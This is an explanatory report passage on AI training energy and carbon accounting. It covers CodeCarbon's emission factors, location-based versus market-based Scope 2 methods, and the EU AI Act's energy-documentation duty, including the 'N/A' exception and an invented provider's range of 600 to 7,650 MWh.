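Emission factors also differ in which emissions they include. Some cover only what power plants emit while operating. Life-cycle factors add emissions from building the plants and producing and transporting their fuel. For French electricity in 2025, the grid operator's life-cycle figure was 48% higher than its figure for generation alone. The percentage difference tends to be large on clean grids because nuclear plants and wind turbines emit almost nothing in operation.

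CodeCarbon mixes the two kinds. Its country values cover the life cycle, its US state values cover only the operation of power plants, and its values for Chinese provinces cover only CO2. The lowest life-cycle value for any source of electricity in its documentation is 26 grams, for wind and hydroelectric power, so Vermont's 24 grams cannot be a life-cycle value. A researcher who used CodeCarbon to compare a job in Vermont with one in France would therefore be comparing two different quantities.

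### CodeCarbon's silent default

CodeCarbon uses the first available value from this list:

1. a carbon intensity that the user has entered;
2. a stored value for the cloud region;
3. a live reading from Electricity Maps, a data service, if the user has an access key;
4. a value for the state, province or local electricity zone, which it has for six countries;
5. a value for the country;
6. a world average of 475 grams per kWh.

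The results file doesn't record which carbon intensity CodeCarbon used. Cloud users are more likely to get a poor estimate, because Amazon and Microsoft don't publish carbon intensities for their regions. CodeCarbon then uses the figure for the machine's location, or the world average if it can't find the location.

A value of 475 grams would be more than eight times the factor used for BLOOM if the job ran in France, and 47% too low if it ran in West Virginia. Users can avoid these errors by entering the carbon intensity by hand. For earlier jobs, they can check the startup log for warnings that can help explain the results.

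### Two carbon intensities for one data center in Iowa

A data center's carbon intensity also depends on whether the calculation counts the clean energy its operator buys. For Google's Iowa data center in 2020, Patterson and colleagues gave a gross figure of 0.478 kg per kWh, based on the local grid, and a net figure of 0.080, which subtracts the clean energy Google bought there. The 475 MWh for BLOOM would come to 227 tons with the gross figure and 38 tons with the net figure.

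Companies make a similar distinction in their emissions reports. The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 rules, which date from 2015, cover emissions from purchased electricity. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the two methods they require:

- The **location-based** method uses the average intensity of the grid where the company operates, like Google's gross figure.
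- The **market-based** method uses the electricity the company has chosen to buy, including through certificates and long-term contracts with wind or solar farms, like Google's net figure.

The location-based method gives every customer on a grid the same emissions factor, so a company can't lower its factor through paperwork. Critics object that the method gives no credit for useful purchases. A company that paid for a new wind farm would report the same factor as a neighbor that bought nothing.

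The market-based method gives companies credit for such purchases, which can help finance new plants. But a company can buy certificates from a wind farm that was already running, or use certificates for solar power at noon to cover a training job at midnight. Dodge and colleagues wrote that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy" and advised against using purchases to decide where or when to run a job. Defenders of the method reply that it is meant to reflect what a company bought, so it needs no physical link to the power the company's computers used.

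Combining the methods carelessly can leave some emissions unreported. In an invented example, a grid generates 50 MWh from wind and 50 MWh from coal, and the coal emits 50 tons. A company that uses 50 MWh buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. If the other customers use the grid average of 500 grams per kWh for their 50 MWh, they report 25 tons, and nobody reports the other 25. To prevent this, they should use the residual mix, which is the electricity that nobody has claimed. Here that is all coal, so they would report 50 tons.

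### The unfinished revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol proposed stricter rules for the market-based method in October 2025. Large organizations would have to match their certificates and contracts to their electricity use hour by hour, and the clean electricity would have to come from a place that could plausibly supply them. Smaller organizations could still match annually. For the location-based method, companies would have to use the most precise emission factor that was free, public and from a credible source.

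Nearly 1,100 responses arrived by the end of January 2026, and support for hourly matching and deliverability was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Opponents argued that the rules would be expensive to follow and could discourage voluntary purchases of clean energy. Supporters said they would make the figures more accurate and direct money toward plants that generate when and where companies need power. Some wanted to go further and accept claims only from newer projects. Many respondents expected the location-based proposal to make reports more accurate, but others doubted that the most detailed factor is always the most accurate, or that moving electricity use to cleaner hours does much to reduce real emissions.

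In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches further instead of choosing one. GHG Protocol had planned a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027, but it is now writing a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. The consultation is now planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

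The working group planned to meet in September to review the comments, according to Trellis' July news report *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. Trellis' climate standards tracker, *What's next* (2026), lists that meeting but no decision from it. As of early December 2026, the 2015 rules still apply, so a company can report its training emissions using clean energy matched over a whole year.

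Before then, the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its clean energy hourly, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

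### Choosing a factor and publishing the energy

Until the new standard arrives, the GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another. This approach also works for reporting emissions from training jobs.

| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| What was this job's share of the grid's emissions? | The average intensity of the regional grid while the job ran |
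| What was its total footprint, including hardware manufacturing? | The same average, with life-cycle emissions |
| How would emissions change if the job moved, waited or didn't run? | Marginal intensity for the places and times being compared |
| What emissions remain after the developer's clean-energy purchases? | A market-based figure, next to the location-based one |
| Which of two models took less electricity to train? | Kilowatt-hours, with no carbon factor |

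If a developer publishes only one of these emissions figures, readers cannot work out the others. With CodeCarbon's state factors, for example, emissions of 100 tons could come from 112 MWh in West Virginia or about 4,170 MWh in Vermont. Readers cannot infer anything about energy use from a market-based figure of zero, such as Meta's for Llama 4. If the developer also publishes the kilowatt-hours, location and dates, readers can apply whichever emissions factor suits their question and redo the calculation when better grid data become available.

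## The EU's duty to document a model's energy use

Developers published most of the energy figures in the earlier sections by choice. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required some of them to document energy use. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models, which are companies and other organizations that put a model capable of many different tasks, such as a large language model, on the EU market. Providers don't have to publish the energy figure, and the official wording largely leaves them to decide which runs and equipment to include.

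### One line in Annex XI

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the contents. In the text that the European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted, point (d) covers the computing resources used for training, such as the number of arithmetic operations, and the training time. Point (e) reads, in full, "known or estimated energy consumption of the model." A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from information about the computing resources. Point (e) doesn't specify a unit or method, and it's unclear whether it means the energy for training the model, running it, or both.

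Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk," which the 2024 Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the exemption narrowly, so that a provider loses it by, for example, charging for the model or licensing it only for research. A fully open model such as Olmo could still qualify, so the duty may not apply to its developer, which has some of the most detailed energy records.

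### The Model Documentation Form

In 2025, industry, academics and civil society groups helped write a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act. Providers that sign it fill in a standard *Model Documentation Form* for each model. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, they must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market.

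The AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and national regulators can see the energy and computing entries.

| Entry | Detail for the AI Office | Detail for national regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Elapsed days and hardware days (such as H100-days), to at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Computation for training | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 |
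| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" | The same |
| Computation for running the model | Operations for a test task chosen by the provider, to at least two significant figures | The same |

Providers also describe how they measured or estimated each amount. There is no entry for the energy used to run the model.

Neither authority receives the form automatically. The AI Office has to request it, for itself or for a national regulator, and must give a legal basis and ask only for the items it strictly needs. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form without asking, but neither they nor the public have access to the energy entries.

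A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if it can't estimate it because a computing or hardware supplier hasn't given it critical information. It should then state what kind of information is missing. A company that rents GPUs might not know the servers' power draw or the data center's PUE. But the form also requires hardware days, which are enough for a static estimate if the chip's rated power is public. The exception makes more sense for a chip whose power is secret, as that of Google's TPU v2 was in 2019.

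### Which computing counts

The Commission's guidelines explain how to estimate training compute, the number of operations used for training, so that providers can tell whether a model crosses the Act's thresholds. They give no method for estimating energy use, but a provider without power readings could use their rules to decide what to include in an energy estimate.

Providers can choose between two methods:

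- **Hardware-based:** number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilization
- **Architecture-based:** the number of operations in one pass through the model and back × the number of passes, which for many language models is about 6 × parameters × training tokens

One example in European Commission (2025) is a model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Each GPU has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilization of 50%, the training took about 6.6 × 10^23 operations. The second method gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations for another model, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

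Providers should be confident that their estimate is within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. Assuming 50% utilization can easily cause a larger error. For GPT-3, which ran at about 20%, that assumption would have made the operation count 2.5 times too high.

For a model without systemic risk, training compute includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. Providers calculate a broader, cumulative total to determine whether a model poses systemic risk.

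| Work | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the released model | Yes |
| Earlier training of parameters that the model reuses | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments | Not required |
| Evaluating the model | Not required |
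| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | Not required |

If a provider generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, for example, all 100 count.

The guidelines don't mention hyperparameter searches, but they exclude computing that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans." That describes most searches, since a researcher usually looks at the results and picks the settings for the next run. The exclusion fits less well when software picks the settings. In successive halving, the surviving trial's earlier steps would count if its parameters end up in the released model, but the eliminated trials probably would not.

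The guidelines also don't settle whether steps lost in a crash of the final run count as training compute. After a crash, the run restarts from a saved copy of the model, and the computer has to repeat any steps it took after saving that copy. The lost steps used as much electricity as the others, but they didn't help produce the model.

Including the energy used to train reused parameters can make a large difference to a model's total. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) cites 7.6 MWh for fine-tuning Bloomz-7B, a small relative of BLOOM, and 51.7 MWh for the original training. Counting both gives 59.3 MWh, nearly eight times the figure for fine-tuning alone.

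### An invented provider: 600 or 7,650 MWh

Suppose a provider has logged 1 million GPU-hours for its final runs and 4 million for development, a split close to Olmo 3's. It used H100 servers with eight GPUs each, and no development run supplied parameters or training data for the final model. For simplicity, all the runs have the same averages: 600 watts per GPU, 7.7 kW per server (rated at 10.2 kW), and a data center PUE of 1.2.

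| Runs included | GPUs only, measured power | Servers and PUE, measured power | Servers and PUE, rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 600 MWh | 1,155 MWh | 1,530 MWh |
| Final and development runs | 3,000 MWh | 5,775 MWh | 7,650 MWh |

The highest figure is almost 13 times the lowest. Including development multiplies the energy by 5, and the choice of equipment and power figure multiplies it by up to 2.55.

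The provider could defend either extreme. It could justify 600 MWh by pointing out that the guidelines leave most development out of training compute and that the form doesn't require it to include servers or cooling. It could justify 7,650 MWh by arguing that development runs are also training and that Annex XI allows estimates based on computing resources. The middle column is the most accurate, but the provider still has to choose between its two figures, 1,155 and 5,775 MWh.

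The AI Office could detect some of these choices by comparing entries. The final runs took about 42,000 H100-days, which the provider could enter as 4 × 10^4. Dividing 600 MWh by the rounded time gives 625 watts per GPU, which suggests that the figure leaves out the servers. Dividing 7,650 MWh by it gives about 8 kW per GPU, which is impossible for an H100, so the energy figure must cover more runs than the training time does. National regulators see only a range of months, so they couldn't make this check. They would have to rely on the provider's description of its method, which has a recommended length of 100 words, enough to state which runs and equipment the figure includes.

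The operation count wouldn't resolve the question for them either. At 50% utilization, the final runs took 1.8 × 10^24 operations and all the runs together took 8.9 × 10^24. Both totals are below the systemic-risk threshold. A regulator that receives only the power of ten could see 10^24 in both cases.

### The complaint about "N/A"

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislative process, called the energy exception a loophole soon after the Code came out (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). That October he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the exception violates the Act and makes its transparency rules unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

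The wording of Annex XI supports him, because it requires a known or an estimated figure and doesn't provide for leaving it out. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Code can't override the Act, but the Commission has said that for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that enters "N/A", as the form allows, therefore has little reason to expect a challenge.

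Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026, and asked the Commission to explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code. She closed the inquiry on October 8 with non-binding conclusions, encouraging the Commission to fulfill the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

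### Methods, standards and enforcement in late 2026

Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods through a delegated act, which supplements a law with detailed rules. AI's energy use was already hard to measure when legislators negotiated the Act. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said "it was hardly possible to measure it," according to Euronews (2024).

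In April 2026, the Commission asked developers and their suppliers to contribute to a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions, in a consultation that closed in May. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study covers development, training and use, and will inform a measurement framework and a possible energy label for AI. No delegated act appears to have followed by early December, so providers still choose their own methods.

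Technical standards are also unfinished. The Act requires the Commission to request standards on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The SDIA, an alliance that works on sustainable digital infrastructure, notes that the Commission sent a first request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. Once official standards exist, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a benefit the Code doesn't offer. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudswoman called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop standards.

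The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give organizations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the regulation did not suspend or postpone the existing duties of general-purpose model providers.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. The procedures for investigations and fines were still in draft in October. Under that draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft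 lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Public meters or confidential estimates

Critics want the rules to require more than a confidential estimate. The Green Software Foundation considers the Act's binding provisions much weaker than its opening statement that AI should be environmentally friendly, and the SDIA calls companies' duties "meager." Publishing energy data would let outsiders find mistakes. For example, the likely double count in BLOOM's 81 tons can be spotted only because the researchers published their power measurements. Customers could also compare models' energy use before choosing one.

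Even with perfect meters, the hypothetical provider could report either 1,155 or 5,775 MWh depending on what it counted as training, so published figures would also need a common definition of the term.

The argument for confidentiality is that energy use can reveal how much computing a company put into a model. A competitor who saw 1,155 MWh and knew that it covered only final runs on H100s could estimate that those runs took about 1 million GPU-hours and 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The form protects this information inconsistently, since national regulators receive only the order of magnitude of the computation but the energy to two significant figures. Meta has published GPU-hours for its Llama models for years, so some developers evidently don't consider the information that sensitive.

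Opponents of stricter rules also warn that such rules could slow innovation and burden small providers, according to Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025). This is a reasonable objection to compulsory metering, because a small company that rents GPUs can't install a meter in someone else's data center. Estimates take only a few multiplications once the company has its GPU-hours, so the objection to them is weak. The cloud company is better placed to supply the power and PUE figures that the estimates also need.

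Others argue that energy rules belong in separate laws on data centers. The Commission approved an energy rating scheme for data centers in September 2026, subject to a two-month review by the Parliament and Council, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. Ratings could help providers estimate cooling and other overhead, but a rating for a building that trains many models can't show how much electricity each model used. Even the building's total consumption may be hard to obtain. Also in September 2026, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, arguing that EU rules keep individual data centers' energy and water use secret, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026).
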